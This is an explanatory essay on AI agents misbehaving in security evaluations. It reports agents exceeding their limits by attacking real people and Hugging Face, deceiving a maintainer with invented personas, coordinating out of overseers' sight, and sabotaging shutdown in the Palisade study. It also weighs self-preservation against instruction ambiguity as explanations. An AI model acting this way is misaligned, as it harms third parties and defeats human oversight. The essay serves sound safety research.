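The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

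| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 tends to go beyond its task when the task is hard, these figures suggest how often it would do so under the same conditions, but not in which runs. The best guess for any single run is that the model will stay within its task. That guess would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed all the runs that mattered, where the model went beyond its task.

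Knowing about the tendency also would not have let anyone predict what the agent would do. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model also mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research. An observer who knew that the agent wanted to solve the challenge could not have predicted that it would pursue those two people, just as knowing a language model's goal does not reveal which inconsistent errors it will make on a long task.

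The percentages are also uncertain. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI adds that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

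AISI reviewed every run in this evaluation and found 10 bad ones, or 8%. But it reviewed this evaluation because a security alarm had gone off, so treating 8% as the normal rate for such tests would probably overstate how often agents misbehave. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

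AISI attributes the agents' actions to persistent pursuit of the task and describes the deception as a by-product. Its evidence is mixed on whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people or thought the people were part of the exercise. An agent that would deceive anyone to finish a task would probably continue after learning that its targets are real, while one that thought they were fictional might stop. Both agents could have the same goal and produce the same transcript, but only the first would be dangerous outside a test.

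### What research on apes can teach

Several teams of psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they taught chimpanzees signs from American Sign Language. Washoe, the most famous of the chimpanzees, saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Her teachers could take this as a name she had invented, but she might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace reviewed film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing copied what the teachers had just signed.

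Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this research with claims that AI systems scheme against their users. They find that both rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper controls, and use descriptions that assume humanlike beliefs and desires instead of testing for them.

The Hugging Face investigation relies less on anecdotes because it counts how many agents took each action, although AI readers chose many of the passages it quotes. Keeping its language neutral is harder. The agents wrote of altruism and sacrifice, as we would expect of models trained on human writing, but "took part in a project that lowered its own chance of passing" describes the same conduct with fewer assumptions.

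The investigation's biggest gap is the lack of a control. Researchers could put similar agents in a sealed copy of the test and tell half of them, truthfully, that nobody will check how they obtained their flags. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, the agents told this should submit their flags and leave the simulated company alone. If the original agents mostly copied the agents around them, some of the agents told this should still join an attack. OpenAI has shut down the research model, but researchers could still run the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol.

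A small experiment of this kind has already overturned one attribution of self-preservation. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that models working through a series of maths problems sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut their computer down, even when told to allow it. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) noticed that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they added a clear statement that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A model trying to preserve itself should have kept resisting, so an attempt to finish the assigned work explains the results better.

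Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, because ExploitGym's instructions explicitly stated the permitted route and many agents wrote that they were going beyond it. Ambiguity could explain more of what happened at AISI, which had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or to leave real people alone. Repeating the AISI runs with a clear prohibition would show how much of the agents' behavior was due to ambiguity.

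### Acting without a settled motive

People responsible for safety can reply that they don't need to settle this argument before acting. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using internal software as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June without any view about what the agents wanted. When AISI's alarm went off a month later, its staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, long before anyone had a theory of the agents' motives.

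This reply is convincing about emergencies but less so about what to change afterwards, because the remedies depend on the cause. If the agents attacked because they misunderstood the scoring, a clearer description of it might prevent the next attack. If they attacked because their tasks were impossible, developers should check that every task has a solution, as AISI now plans to do. If agents follow whatever the group is doing, keeping them apart is more important. Tighter limits on internet access help in every case, but developers can't impose them on an agent whose job is to work online.

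A warning alone is also not enough to forecast what a similar model would do elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects such a full inquiry to take weeks or months. The agreement under which Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI covered neither question.
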